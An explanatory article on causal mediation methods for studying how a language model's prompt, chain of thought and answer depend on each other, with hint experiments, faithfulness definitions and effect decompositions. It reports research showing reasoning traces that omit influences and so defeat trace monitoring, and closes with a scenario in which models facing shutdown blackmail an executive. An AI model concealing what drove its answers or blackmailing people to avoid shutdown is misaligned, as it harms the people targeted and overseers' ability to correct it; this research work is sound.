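# Joint causal analysis of prompt, reasoning and answer in language models

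## Prompt, reasoning and answer as three linked variables

Joint causal analysis of prompt, reasoning and answer uses experiments to find out what a language model's answer depends on. A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it takes all the text so far, computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it and repeats. Many models write out some reasoning before they answer. Researchers call this a *chain of thought* (CoT), while the term *reasoning trace* covers any text a model writes between prompt and answer. The *prompt* is everything the model receives before it starts to reason, including instructions, the question, examples and documents. The *answer* is the final output, whose probability or correctness the experimenter measures.

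The simplest test case is a multiple-choice question with a hint. Asked "Which is the driest continent?", with the options A Africa, B Antarctica, C Australia and D Asia, a model may write that Antarctica gets very little snow and counts as a desert, and correctly answer B. If the sentence "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C" comes before the question, the model may instead write that desert covers much of Australia's interior and that rain there is scarce, and answer C without mentioning the professor in its reasoning. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, used hints of this form and picked the hinted option at random from those the model had not chosen without the hint.

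### Three arrows

The relations between prompt, trace and answer can be drawn as a graph with three arrows. An arrow from one variable to another means that changing the first, with everything else held fixed, can change the second. One arrow runs from prompt to trace, because the model writes the trace in response to the prompt. Another runs from trace to answer, because the trace is in the model's context when it answers. This makes the trace a *mediator*, a variable through which a cause acts on an outcome. The third arrow runs directly from prompt to answer, because the prompt, including the professor's sentence, is also still in context when the model chooses a letter.

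Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CASE*, write the process as a product of two probabilities:

p(trace, answer | prompt) = p(trace | prompt) × p(answer | prompt, trace)

The prompt appears in both factors. If the model answered from the trace alone, the last factor would be p(answer | trace), and there would be no direct arrow from prompt to answer. The ordinary design of a language model doesn't ensure this. Attention lets each new token draw on earlier ones, so the answer tokens have access to both the prompt and the trace. Wang and colleagues have to block the direct route by masking the prompt tokens while the model writes its answer.

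An arrow in the causal graph shows a possible influence, which may have no effect on a particular task. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?* that a model free to draw on all earlier text can behave like any part of the full graph. They sort models into four causal structures according to the arrows their experiments detect. For models with a separate thinking stage, Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation or Causation*, split the trace into the thinking and the worked steps that follow it, which gives four variables. Three are enough for most purposes, since the thinking and the worked steps both lie between prompt and answer.

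### Observing and intervening

Suppose that in a thousand transcripts of the continent question, some with the hint and some without, traces about Australian deserts nearly always come before the answer C. Two quite different models would produce this correlation, and their transcripts would look the same. In one, the desert argument leads to C. In the other, the hint settles the answer by itself and also makes the model write a matching argument, so deleting the argument would not change the answer.

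An *intervention* tells the two models apart. It sets a variable to a chosen value instead of letting the language model produce it, which cuts the arrows that normally lead into that variable. To intervene on the trace, the experimenter inserts a stored trace after the prompt, in place of the one the model would have written, and has the model write only the answer. The hint no longer shapes the trace, so it cannot make the trace and answer agree by influencing both. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) calls a trace necessary if changing it changes the answer. The paper notes that transcripts alone cannot establish this, so an experimenter has to change the trace and observe the answer.

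Language models suit this kind of work better than people do. In *Direct and Indirect Effects*, whose definitions Zaman and Srivastava adopt, Pearl (2001) observes that separating a drug's own effect from the effect of what patients do in response would require testing the same patients twice, treated and untreated, which is rarely feasible. An experimenter can give a model the same question any number of times and can insert a trace saved from one run into another. However, the output usually varies between runs because models normally pick tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities. A hint therefore shifts the probability that the model answers C, and comparing one run with the hint to one without it provides little evidence of that shift. In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) estimate such probabilities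 from batches of 1,000 sampled traces. Even then, they make no claim about any single response, since a response that ended in C with the hint might have ended in C without it.

### What changes and what stays fixed

Experiments on the continent question differ in what they do to the hint and to the trace. The model writes a new answer in each experiment, except where researchers only read transcripts.

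| What the experimenter does | Prompt | Trace | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads existing transcripts | as found | as found | Do hint, trace and answer go together? |
| Adds the hint and lets the model reason afresh | altered | regenerated | How much does the hint matter, by any route? |
| Adds the hint above a stored trace | altered | fixed | Does the hint matter once this trace is in place? |
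| Swaps the trace under the same prompt | fixed | altered | Does the trace matter, given this prompt? |

Adding the hint and letting the model reason afresh measures the hint's whole influence, as an ordinary controlled experiment would. Pearl calls this the total effect. Adding the hint above an unchanged trace measures only the hint's effect with that trace held fixed. The stored trace is about Antarctic snowfall and ends in B. If the model still answers B, the hint does not override this particular trace. The hint could still be harmful, because a model that saw it from the start might never have written about Antarctic snowfall.

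The narrower question is sometimes the right one. Pearl's example is a discrimination suit in which an American court asked whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race and everything else had been the same. Race may well have affected the employee's qualifications, which are the mediator here, but the employer is responsible only for the direct effect of race on its decision, so the comparison holds qualifications fixed.

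The influence that runs through the mediator is harder to isolate than the direct influence. An experimenter can block the route through the trace by holding the trace fixed, but can't block the direct route this way because no variable lies between prompt and answer there. Pearl's solution is to keep the cause at one value and give the mediator the value it would have taken under the other. For the continent question, that means removing the hint from the prompt and pasting in the desert trace that the model wrote when the hint was there. If the answer changes from B to C, the influence passed through the trace. Each of these comparisons has its own formula, and the direct and indirect effects do not always add up to the total effect.

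### Faithfulness

The main reason for running such experiments is that people read traces as explanations. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 papers on chain-of-thought reasoning from April 2024 to June 2025 and found that 21.7% relied on the trace being a true account of the model's computation for a method or a safety argument. Among the medical papers, 14 out of 35 did so. GPT-4o classified the papers from excerpts, so the percentages are estimates. AI companies also monitor traces for signs of misbehaviour, but such monitoring is of little use against an influence that leaves no sign in the text.

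Tests with hints give a rough idea of how often that happens. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) added six kinds of hint to 498 multiple-choice questions and gave them to 12 open-weight reasoning models. When a hint changed a model's answer, the reasoning trace acknowledged the hint in 39.7% of cases for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash, the lowest rate, and 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the highest. Such rates depend partly on how the traces are classified. Young had earlier applied three classification methods to the same 10,276 cases and got rates spanning 12.9 percentage points.

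*Faithfulness* is the degree to which a reasoning trace reflects what determined the answer. This definition is graded, following Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), who argued in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that explanations may be unable to meet a yes-or-no standard and that a graded one would be more useful in practice. Definitions differ in other ways. Wang and colleagues call a process faithful if the prompt influences the answer only through the trace, so that anyone who knows the trace learns nothing more about the answer from the prompt. Barez and colleagues set four requirements: the steps must matter to the conclusion, the conclusion must depend on the steps, the trace must disclose the critical causes, and the reasoning should be sound. They accept that a faithful trace need not put every internal computation into words.

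The hint example can meet one of these definitions without meeting the other. Suppose the desert trace is enough to produce C, and the professor's sentence has no further effect once the trace is there. The process is then faithful by Wang and colleagues' definition, because all of the hint's influence went through the trace. It falls short of Barez and colleagues' definition because the trace leaves out the professor's opinion, which was a critical cause. Research has split in the same way. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) distinguishes work on whether the answer depends on the trace from work on whether the trace discloses the parts of the prompt that influenced the answer.

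*Thought Branches* (2025) lists several ways a hint could affect the answer through a reasoning trace that never mentions it. The hint might induce reasoning so poor that the same model, without the hint, would detect the flaw at once. It might bias the reasoning slightly at many points, so that no single sentence reveals its influence. Or it might change only the framing at the start or the weighing of evidence near the end.

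Zaman and Srivastava found evidence of this in three small and medium-sized models. When the hint had switched the answer, at least 80% of the traces did not mention it, for every dataset and kind of hint they tried. Yet when they took traces that were written under the professor hint but apparently did not mention it, and moved them to a prompt without the hint, the probability of the hinted answer changed in all their settings. Some of those traces may have mentioned the hint, because the language model that checked for mentions caught only 31% of them. Bürger and colleagues studied harder questions, which a model almost never gets right without a trace. On a thyroid-diagnosis task, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of Qwen3-8B's correct answers, and the traces almost never mentioned this influence.

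Zaman and Srivastava conclude that a trace that doesn't mention a hint may be merely incomplete, because any short account of a large computation leaves things out. When they sampled one of their models 16 times on the same question, at least one trace acknowledged the professor close to 90% of the time. But the rate barely rose with more samples when the hint was in the prompt's metadata or in a pattern of black squares, so this kind of incompleteness cannot be the full explanation. Barez and colleagues reply that any notable degree of unfaithfulness remains dangerous, even if the tests overstate it. Part of this disagreement is about what "unfaithfulness" means. What a trace did is separate from what it mentions, so an experimenter needs an intervention to establish the first and a careful reading to establish the second.

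### One variable at a time

Altering the hint or the trace and watching only the answer can mislead an experimenter who wants to know what the trace did. Pearl gives a medical example in which a patient takes aspirin only when he is on a certain drug, and the drug works on him only in the presence of aspirin. If he is given the drug while his aspirin is held at its earlier level of zero, the drug appears useless. A hint would behave like the drug if it swayed the model only when the trace had left room for doubt. It would then have no effect when added above a trace that argues firmly for Antarctica.

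The reverse can also happen. Suppose either the hint or the desert trace is enough to make a model answer C. Starting with both, the experimenter removes the hint and keeps the trace, and the model still answers C. She then restores the hint and swaps in the Antarctica trace, and the model again answers C. She would infer that neither prompt nor trace matters, and that the answer must come from something else, perhaps what the model memorised in training. But if she had removed the hint and swapped the trace in the same run, the answer would have changed to B. If she had instead started with no hint and the Antarctica trace, either adding the hint or swapping in the desert trace would have changed the answer from B to C, and adding the two effects together would have counted the same influence twice. Changing only one variable at a time can therefore mislead her about what the prompt does,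 what the trace does and what the answer depends on.

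## Direct, indirect and interaction effects from four conditions

A *crossed design* runs all four combinations of two prompts and two reasoning traces. Changing only the hint in the prompt in one run and only the trace in another leaves out the combination in which both change. From all four results, an experimenter can work out how much of the prompt's influence on the answer was direct, how much went through the trace, and how much depended on the combination of prompt and trace.

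### The four conditions

Let a be the reference prompt and a' the altered prompt. For the continent question, a is the question alone and a' is the question with the professor's opinion in front of it. M(a), the trace the model writes under a, argues for Antarctica. M(a'), the trace it writes under a', argues for Australia. Y(prompt, trace) is the outcome when the model answers with that prompt and that trace in its context. The outcome can be any number the experimenter chooses, and here it is the probability of the correct answer, B.

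| | Antarctica trace, M(a) | Desert trace, M(a') |
|---|---|---|
| No hint, a | Y(a, M(a)) | Y(a, M(a')) |
| Hint, a' | Y(a', M(a)) | Y(a', M(a')) |

In Y(a, M(a)) and Y(a', M(a')), the model answers after its own trace, as in ordinary use. The experimenter has to build the other two conditions, which are hybrids. For Y(a, M(a')), she removes the hint and pastes in the desert trace. For Y(a', M(a)), she keeps the hint and pastes in the Antarctica trace.

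M(a') covers a whole range of possible traces, some likelier than others, so Y(a, M(a')) is an average over them:

Y(a, M(a')) = Σ p(m | a') × p(correct answer | a, m)

The sum is over all possible traces m, which are too many to list, but sampling gives a good estimate. The experimenter has the model write, say, 500 traces under a', pastes each one after a, has the model answer once per trace, and calculates the share of correct answers.

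The hybrids are harder to study in people. *Disentangling Causal Mechanisms in Conjoint Experiments Using Mediation* (Aklin, Goplerud and colleagues, 2026) examines how voters choose between invented candidates. The cause is the candidate's race, and the mediator is the party the voter assumes the candidate belongs to. One hybrid is a voter's choice about a Black candidate with the party that voter would have assumed for a white candidate. One group of respondents guesses parties and another group votes. Combining their answers requires assuming that how people link race to party is unrelated to how they would vote on a given profile, after allowing for what is known about each person. This assumption is unnecessary when a language model's reasoning trace has been saved.

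Aklin and colleagues also recommend a check that carries over well to language models. They run a plain experiment, in which respondents see the candidate's race but not the party, and compare its result with the one they calculate from the other two groups. The equivalent is to paste M(a) back under a and see whether the accuracy matches that of uninterrupted runs. If it doesn't, the pasting is changing the answers, perhaps because of a lost line break or a missing marker at the end of the reasoning, and the hybrids will have the same fault.

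### Three ways to undo the alteration

Start with the hinted run, where both the prompt and the trace are the altered versions. The experimenter can restore the prompt, the trace, or both. Restoring both gives the total effect:

total effect = Y(a, M(a)) − Y(a', M(a'))

Restoring only the prompt, with the desert trace still in place, gives the *pure direct effect*:

pure direct effect = Y(a, M(a')) − Y(a', M(a'))

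Restoring only the trace, with the hint still in place, gives the *pure indirect effect*:

pure indirect effect = Y(a', M(a)) − Y(a', M(a'))

If the benefit of restoring the prompt were the same whichever trace was there, the pure direct and pure indirect effects would add up to the total. The *interaction* is whatever remains when they don't:

interaction = total effect − pure direct effect − pure indirect effect

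Each of the three effects subtracts Y(a', M(a')). The total effect therefore contributes it once with a minus sign, and taking away the two pure effects contributes it twice with a plus sign. One copy survives with a plus sign, which leaves the two ordinary conditions minus the two hybrids:

interaction = [Y(a, M(a)) + Y(a', M(a'))] minus [Y(a, M(a')) + Y(a', M(a))]

The pure direct effect, the pure indirect effect and the interaction are defined so that they sum to the total effect. The sum holds for any four numbers, so it assumes nothing about how the model works. VanderWeele (2013) proposed this split in *A Three-way Decomposition of a Total Effect* after noticing that what researchers often called an indirect effect was a pure indirect effect plus an interaction.

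Grouping the terms differently makes the interaction easier to read:

interaction = [Y(a, M(a)) − Y(a', M(a))] minus [Y(a, M(a')) − Y(a', M(a'))]

The first bracket is the effect of the prompt with the Antarctica trace, and the second is its effect with the desert trace. The interaction is the difference between them, and exchanging the roles of prompt and trace gives the same number. VanderWeele and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2014), in *Attributing Effects to Interactions*, describe this contrast, with two terms added and two subtracted, as the standard measure of interaction on the additive scale for any two exposures. A positive interaction means that the combined effect of the reference prompt and the reference trace exceeds the sum of their separate effects, while a negative one means that their effects overlap or interfere with each other.

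### Redundancy

Suppose the reference prompt asks when a shop closes and includes a note saying it closes at six. The altered prompt omits the note. Under the reference prompt, the model copies the time into its trace. Under the altered prompt, it writes that it has no information and will have to guess. The model answers correctly whenever the time appears anywhere in its context.

| Condition | Prompt and trace | Accuracy |
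|---|---|---|
| Y(a, M(a)) | note in the prompt, time in the trace | 1 |
| Y(a, M(a')) | note in the prompt, no time in the trace | 1 |
| Y(a', M(a)) | no note in the prompt, time in the trace | 1 |
| Y(a', M(a')) | no note in the prompt, no time in the trace | 0 |

In the intact run, the note is in the prompt and the time is in the trace. Accuracy stays at 1 if an experimenter only deletes the note or only swaps in the uninformed trace, but it falls to 0 if she does both.

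The total effect is 1 − 0 = 1. The pure direct effect is also 1 − 0 = 1, because restoring the note is enough to repair the answer, and the pure indirect effect is 1 for the same reason. The interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. Adding it to the direct and indirect effects removes the double counting and gives the total effect, 1 + 1 − 1 = 1.

### Both needed

If either the hint or the desert trace is enough to make the model answer C to the continent question, the model answers B only when the hint is absent and the trace is the one about Antarctica.

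| Condition | Prompt and trace | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Y(a, M(a)) | no hint, Antarctica trace | 1 |
| Y(a, M(a')) | no hint, desert trace | 0 |
| Y(a', M(a)) | hint, Antarctica trace | 0 |
| Y(a', M(a')) | hint, desert trace | 0 |

Either edit alone lowers the intact run's accuracy from 1 to 0, so the two effects sum to 2, twice the total effect of 1. Removing the hint from the fully altered run leaves accuracy at 0 because the desert trace is still there, and replacing the desert trace leaves it at 0 because the hint is still there. Both pure effects are therefore 0, so their sum understates the total effect. The interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1.

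*Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* retells a pharmacological example by Pearl and Mackenzie that has the same structure. A drug activates certain proteins in the body and then attacks the disease together with them. Neither the drug nor the activated proteins have any effect on the disease without the other, so the drug's direct and indirect effects are both zero even though the drug works.

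The same example looked like redundancy when the experimenter started from the hint and the desert trace. Either one is enough to produce C, so B requires both the clean prompt and the Antarctica trace. Anyone claiming redundancy should therefore specify the answer and the run from which the edits started.

Averaging avoids the choice of starting run. Aklin and colleagues define the average direct effect as the mean of the prompt's effects under the two kinds of trace, and the average indirect effect as the mean of the trace's effects under the two prompts. These averages always add up to the total effect because each includes half of the interaction. But both averages are 0.5 in the shop example and in the continent example, even though the same single edit has no effect in one and the full effect in the other. The interaction therefore has to be reported alongside the averages.

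Pooling different questions can hide the interaction too. If half the questions behave like the shop example and half like the continent example, the four average accuracies are 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The total effect is 1, the pure effects are 0.5 each, and the interaction is 0. Someone who saw only the averages would conclude that prompt and trace contribute independently, which is false for every question. Calculating the interaction for each question before averaging, and looking at its spread across questions, avoids this mistake.

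### Opposed paths

Direct and indirect effects can also have opposite signs. Pearl uses an old example from medicine, in which a contraceptive pill is suspected of causing thrombosis. Pregnancy also raises the risk of thrombosis, and the pill prevents pregnancies, so the pill's indirect effect is protective. Depending on how many women would otherwise become pregnant, the pill's total effect could be small even if its direct effect is large.

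A reference prompt might include a worked example that the altered prompt omits. The example could help directly by showing the model what form the answer should take, but it could also make the model more likely to copy the example's method into its reasoning, even though that method doesn't fit the new problem.

| Condition | Prompt and trace | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Y(a, M(a)) | example in the prompt, trace written with it | 0.35 |
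| Y(a, M(a')) | example in the prompt, trace written without it | 0.60 |
| Y(a', M(a)) | no example in the prompt, trace written with it | 0.10 |
| Y(a', M(a')) | no example in the prompt, trace written without it | 0.30 |

The total effect is 0.35 − 0.30 = 0.05, and an experimenter who measured only this would conclude that the worked example hardly matters. The pure direct effect is 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30, and the pure indirect effect is 0.10 − 0.30 = −0.20. The interaction is 0.35 − 0.10 − 0.60 + 0.30 = −0.05. These three effects add up to the total effect, since 0.30 − 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.05. The best of the four conditions combines a prompt containing the example with a trace the model wrote without seeing it. This suggests a practical improvement that an experimenter would miss with only the two ordinary runs.

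Researchers often report the share of an effect that passes through a mediator. Here the pure indirect effect divided by the total effect is −0.20 / 0.05, or −400%, which makes no sense as a share. Such percentages are useful only when all the components have the same sign and the total is not close to zero.

### One name for two effects

Editing the intact run and repairing the altered run measure different effects. Swapping the trace in the intact run gives the *total indirect effect*, Y(a, M(a)) − Y(a, M(a')), which equals the pure indirect effect plus the interaction. Changing the prompt in the intact run gives the *total direct effect*, which equals the pure direct effect plus the interaction.

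| Comparison | Name | Made up of |
|---|---|---|
| Y(a, M(a')) − Y(a', M(a')) | pure direct effect | itself |
| Y(a, M(a)) − Y(a', M(a)) | total direct effect | pure direct + interaction |
| Y(a', M(a)) − Y(a', M(a')) | pure indirect effect | itself |
| Y(a, M(a)) − Y(a, M(a')) | total indirect effect | pure indirect + interaction |

De Stavola (2014), in *Multiple Mediators*, describes the two ways to split a total effect into two parts: the pure direct effect plus the total indirect effect, or the total direct effect plus the pure indirect effect. Both are correct. They differ only in whether the interaction counts as direct or indirect, which cannot be determined from the data. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* calls the two versions of each effect "pure natural" and "total natural" effects.

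Many papers refer only to the *natural indirect effect*, without specifying "pure" or "total", but the term has two meanings. Pearl's natural indirect effect keeps the cause at its starting value, here a', and changes only the mediator, so it is the pure indirect effect. VanderWeele uses the same name for the total indirect effect. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026), which studies interaction when researchers replace a model's internal activations, explains the clash in a footnote and adopts VanderWeele's usage, although its formal definition of the natural indirect effect cites Pearl. In the shop example, the natural indirect effect is 1 by Pearl's definition and 0 by VanderWeele's, and in the continent example these values are reversed. Comparing published figures therefore requires checking the formula behind each one.

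The indirect effect also depends on the starting value. If an experimenter starts with the clean prompt, treats the hint as the change, and pastes the desert trace under the clean prompt, she follows Pearl's recipe exactly but gets the total indirect effect from the table above with its sign reversed. Pearl proves that the total effect of a change equals its natural indirect effect minus the natural direct effect of the reverse change. He calls this relationship strange, but in linear models it reduces to the sum of the direct and indirect effects, because reversing a change only flips the sign of its effect. The interaction has the same value and sign in both directions.

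### Fixing the trace at a chosen text

The effects defined so far all use traces that the model wrote under one of the two prompts. An experimenter can also pick a trace m herself and give it to the model under both prompts. The *controlled direct effect* is the difference:

controlled direct effect at m = Y(a, m) − Y(a', m)

The chosen trace might be a neutral paragraph written by hand or an empty one, so that the model answers at once. The result depends on this choice. For Pearl's aspirin patient, for example, the natural direct effect is zero, but the controlled direct effect at a normal dose of aspirin is nonzero.

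Pearl distinguishes these effects by the decisions they inform. A doctor deciding whether to recommend aspirin during treatment needs the controlled effect at each dose. A manufacturer who wants to remove the headaches that the drug causes, and with them the extra aspirin, needs the natural effect, because patients will still take the aspirin they would have taken without the drug. Similarly, the controlled effect is useful to a developer who plans to insert a fixed block of reasoning into every conversation. The pure direct effect, which averages the controlled direct effects over the traces the model writes under a', is useful to someone who wants to know what the hint adds to the traces a model really writes.

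Researchers often measure the total effect and one controlled direct effect, then treat the difference as the indirect effect. Aklin and colleagues warn that this difference also includes interaction. In their experiment on mayoral candidates, they compared the effects of candidates' attributes when respondents saw the candidates' party and when they did not. The difference did not always correspond to an indirect effect. Race had a strong indirect effect through the party that respondents assumed, while political experience had a large direct effect and only a small indirect one.

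VanderWeele's four-way decomposition shows what the shortcut mixes together. It needs one fixed trace m*, and it splits the pure direct effect into a controlled direct effect and a *reference interaction*. The interaction from the crossed design keeps its value and takes the name *mediated interaction*. In the notation that *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* uses, adapted to prompts and traces, the four components are:

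| Component | Formula | Due to |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled direct effect | Y(a, m*) − Y(a', m*) | neither mediation nor interaction |
| Reference interaction | [Y(a, M(a')) − Y(a', M(a'))] minus [Y(a, m*) − Y(a', m*)] | interaction only |
| Mediated interaction | [Y(a, M(a)) − Y(a', M(a))] minus [Y(a, M(a')) − Y(a', M(a'))] | both |
| Pure indirect effect | Y(a', M(a)) − Y(a', M(a')) | mediation only |

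The reference interaction is the change in the prompt's effect when the trace m* is replaced by the trace the model writes under a'. The mediated interaction is the further change when that trace is replaced by the one the model writes under a. The four formulas add up to the total effect, Y(a, M(a)) − Y(a', M(a')), because all the other terms cancel.

We can reuse the worked-example prompt, with an empty trace as m*. Suppose that when the model has to answer at once, it is correct with probability 0.45 with the example and 0.25 without it. The controlled direct effect is then 0.20. The pure direct effect was 0.30, so the reference interaction is 0.10. The example helps more when the model has some reasoning to put into the right form. The mediated interaction is still −0.05 and the pure indirect effect is still −0.20, so the total effect is 0.20 + 0.10 − 0.05 − 0.20 = 0.05. Subtracting the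 controlled direct effect from the total effect, as the shortcut does, gives an indirect effect of −0.15, which matches neither the pure indirect effect of −0.20 nor the total indirect effect of −0.25.

The four-way version requires two extra conditions, Y(a, m*) and Y(a', m*), and its first two components change with the choice of m*. If m* is the trace the model would have written under a', the reference interaction is zero and the decomposition reduces to the three-way split. Most questions about prompts and traces need only the three-way split. The four-way split is worth the extra conditions when the experimenter wants to know whether a direct effect would remain without any reasoning.

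### Probability or log-odds

Whether an interaction exists can depend on the unit of measurement. Because a probability cannot rise above 1, two changes that each help a lot may together help less than the sum of their separate effects. Suppose the fully altered run is correct half the time, restoring either the prompt or the trace alone raises this to 0.90, and restoring both raises it to about 0.99. Measured in probabilities, the pure effects are 0.40 each, the total effect is 0.49, and the interaction is −0.31.

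*Odds* are the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong, and *log-odds* are their natural logarithm. In this example the odds start at 1 to 1. Restoring the prompt or the trace alone raises them to 9 to 1, and restoring both raises them to 81 to 1. Each restoration therefore multiplies the odds by nine, whether or not the other has been made. This adds the same amount to the log-odds each time, so the interaction on the log-odds scale is exactly zero.

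The sign can change as well. For the worked-example prompt the two scales give:

| | Probability | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Pure direct effect | 0.30 | 1.25 |
| Pure indirect effect | −0.20 | −1.35 |
| Interaction | −0.05 | 0.33 |
| Total effect | 0.05 | 0.23 |

Pasting in the trace that copies the example's method lowers accuracy from 0.30 to 0.10 without the example in the prompt, and from 0.60 to 0.35 with it. The second fall is larger in percentage points but smaller in odds, because the first divides the odds by almost four and the second by less than three. Probabilities suit someone who wants to know how many answers will change. Log-odds are closer to how the model computes its output, since it assigns each possible token a score and turns the scores into probabilities at the end. With two possible answers, the log-odds are the difference between their scores, and adding a fixed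 amount to that difference raises a probability of 0.50 much more than one of 0.95.

An experimenter should therefore choose the scale before she sees the results, and be cautious about a small interaction that appears on only one scale. In the shop and continent examples, where the values are 1, 1, 1 and 0 or 1, 0, 0 and 0, the interaction keeps its sign on every scale that increases with probability. However, log-odds are infinite at probabilities of 0 and 1, so a condition with 20 correct answers out of 20 has no usable log-odds estimate without some correction.

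### How many samples it takes

The interaction combines four noisy measurements, so it is harder to estimate precisely than a simple difference. Suppose the experimenter collects n independent answers in each condition and marks each one right or wrong. If the true rate of right answers is p, the standard error of the observed rate (the typical size of its chance error) is √(p(1 − p)/n). This is largest when p is one half, at 0.5/√n.

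When independent measurements are added or subtracted, their squared standard errors add. The total effect, the pure direct effect and the pure indirect effect each involve two conditions:

standard error of a single difference = √(0.25/n + 0.25/n) ≈ 0.71/√n

The interaction involves all four:

standard error of the interaction = √(4 × 0.25/n) = 1/√n

With 100 answers per condition, the standard error is about 0.07 for a single difference and 0.10 for the interaction. Measuring the interaction as precisely as a single difference requires four times as many answers in total, because it takes twice as many conditions and twice as many answers in each.

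Interactions are also often smaller than the effects they modify. With 400 answers per condition, the worked-example prompt's pure direct effect of 0.30 is more than eight standard errors from zero, but its interaction of −0.05 is only one. Reaching two standard errors, roughly the usual threshold for statistical significance, requires 1,600 answers per condition, or 6,400 in total. Even then, a repeat of the experiment would reach the threshold only about half the time. Raising that chance to 80% requires about 3,100 answers per condition. Finding no significant interaction with 100 answers per condition is therefore very weak evidence against an interaction of this size.

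The errors in the effects are also linked, because each effect is calculated using Y(a', M(a')). If the model does badly in that condition by chance, both pure effects come out too large and the interaction too negative. Redundancy produces the same pattern, so noise in a small experiment can be mistaken for it.

These formulas assume that the answers are independent. Ten answers sampled after the same trace all depend on the quality of that trace, so 50 traces with ten answers each give less information than 500 traces with one answer each. Reusing a trace under both prompts usually helps, because the trace's quality affects both sides of the comparison and partly cancels out. This makes the standard error of the direct effect smaller than the formula suggests, so the experimenter should calculate the difference for each trace and take the standard error from the spread of those differences.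 If she wants her conclusion to hold for questions she didn't test, she has to calculate the difference for each question and use the spread across questions instead. A thousand extra samples on the same twenty questions will not make up for the small number of questions.

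## Choosing the altered reasoning

In the crossed design, the model generates the altered trace from the altered prompt, so the experimenter doesn't have to write or edit any reasoning. Many experiments instead keep the prompt fixed and edit the trace, often one step at a time, to find out which parts of the reasoning the answer depends on. The meaning of the result depends on how the experimenter changes the step and what she does with the text after it.

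A step is usually a sentence, although some researchers use whole paragraphs. Suppose a model with the professor's hint in its prompt has written three sentences: "Desert covers much of Australia's interior. Rain there is scarce. So Australia is the driest continent." The experimenter wants to know what the sentence about rain contributes to the answer C.

### Five ways to edit a step

| Edit | What replaces "Rain there is scarce" | Causal question |
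|---|---|---|
| Delete | nothing | Does the model need this step? |
| Corrupt | "Rain there is plentiful" | Does the answer depend on the step's content? |
| Paraphrase | "It hardly ever rains there" | Does the wording matter if the meaning stays the same? |
| Replace by hand | "But I should check Antarctica first" | What does this particular text do at this point? |
| Resample | whatever the model writes when it continues from the first sentence again | What difference did it make that the model wrote this step, when it could have written another? |

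Deletion is the easiest edit to apply to many steps at once, but it shortens the trace and can leave the next sentence referring to something that is gone. Corrupting a step avoids these problems by keeping its form. In *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) corrupt mathematical reasoning by shifting each number in a step up or down by 1, 2 or 3, which leaves the step's length and wording almost unchanged. They delete steps that have no numbers. For general-knowledge questions, they have GPT-5 write a subtly wrong version of the step, such as one in which train stations sell books and periodicals.

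A paraphrase is mainly useful as a control. If rewording a step changes the answer, some of the effect of a corrupted or handwritten step may come from its wording. Experimenters can fully control the content of a step by writing it themselves, or they can borrow sentences from another model or another run. But the model might never have generated such a sentence at that point, so its response may reveal little about how it normally reasons. Resampling avoids this problem because the model generates the new text, but it gives the experimenter less control over the content.

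### The steps after the edit

Once she has edited the step, the experimenter can keep the original later steps or have the model write new ones. Let s be the original step and s' the edited one, and let L(s) and L(s') be the later steps that the model writes after each. With the prompt and the earlier steps fixed, the two comparisons are:

effect with later steps kept = Y(s, L(s)) − Y(s', L(s))

effect with later steps regenerated = Y(s, L(s)) − Y(s', L(s'))

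The later steps lie between the edited step and the answer, just as the whole trace lies between the prompt and the answer. Keeping the later steps unchanged therefore gives the edited step's total direct effect, while regenerating them gives its total effect. Subtracting the total direct effect from the total effect leaves Y(s', L(s)) − Y(s', L(s')), the pure indirect effect, which passes through the later steps.

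The two comparisons can lead to opposite conclusions. If the experimenter corrupts the sentence about rain and keeps the rest, the trace still ends with "So Australia is the driest continent". The model can copy this, so it will probably answer C whatever the rain sentence contributed. If she regenerates the ending, the model may decide that Antarctica must be drier and answer B. Or it may write that Australia in fact gets very little rain, and answer C.

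Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, keep later steps. To guard against copying, they first remove every step that states the answer or is enough to produce it alone. Zhao and colleagues instead cut the trace off after the step under study and add the words "The final result is", which makes the model answer at once. This measures how the step affects the answer the model would give at that moment, before later reasoning can pass on or undo the effect.

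### Resampling

*Thought Branches* argues for resampling. To resample a sentence, the experimenter keeps the prompt and everything the model wrote before that sentence, discards the rest, and has the model continue to a final response. She repeats this many times because the continuations differ. Some begin with a sentence that means much the same as the original, and others begin with one that means something different. The paper separates these two groups using sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place sentences with similar meanings close together. A new sentence counts as different if its similarity to the original is below the median.

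The importance of a sentence S is then the distance between two distributions of outcomes:

importance(S) = D[p(outcome | a different sentence in place of S) ‖ p(outcome | S present)]

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For distributions P and Q, it is the sum of P × log(P/Q) over all outcomes, and it is zero when the two are identical. With two outcomes and natural logarithms, D is about 0.10 when the rate of a behaviour falls from 80% to 60%, and about 0.002 when it falls from 80% to 77.5%. D measures the size of a change but not its direction.

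The main scenario comes from earlier research at Anthropic. The model plays Alex, an AI system with access to a consulting firm's email. At 4:53 pm it reads that the chief technology officer, Kyle Johnson, will wipe it at 5 pm, and other messages reveal that Johnson is having an affair. *Thought Branches* gave this scenario to four open-weight reasoning models: two Qwen models, Nvidia's Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Ultra and DeepSeek-R1-0528. For each model, the researchers took 20 traces that had ended in blackmail and generated 100 continuations from every sentence. GPT-4.1-mini sorted the responses into six categories, from acceptance of the shutdown to explicit blackmail.

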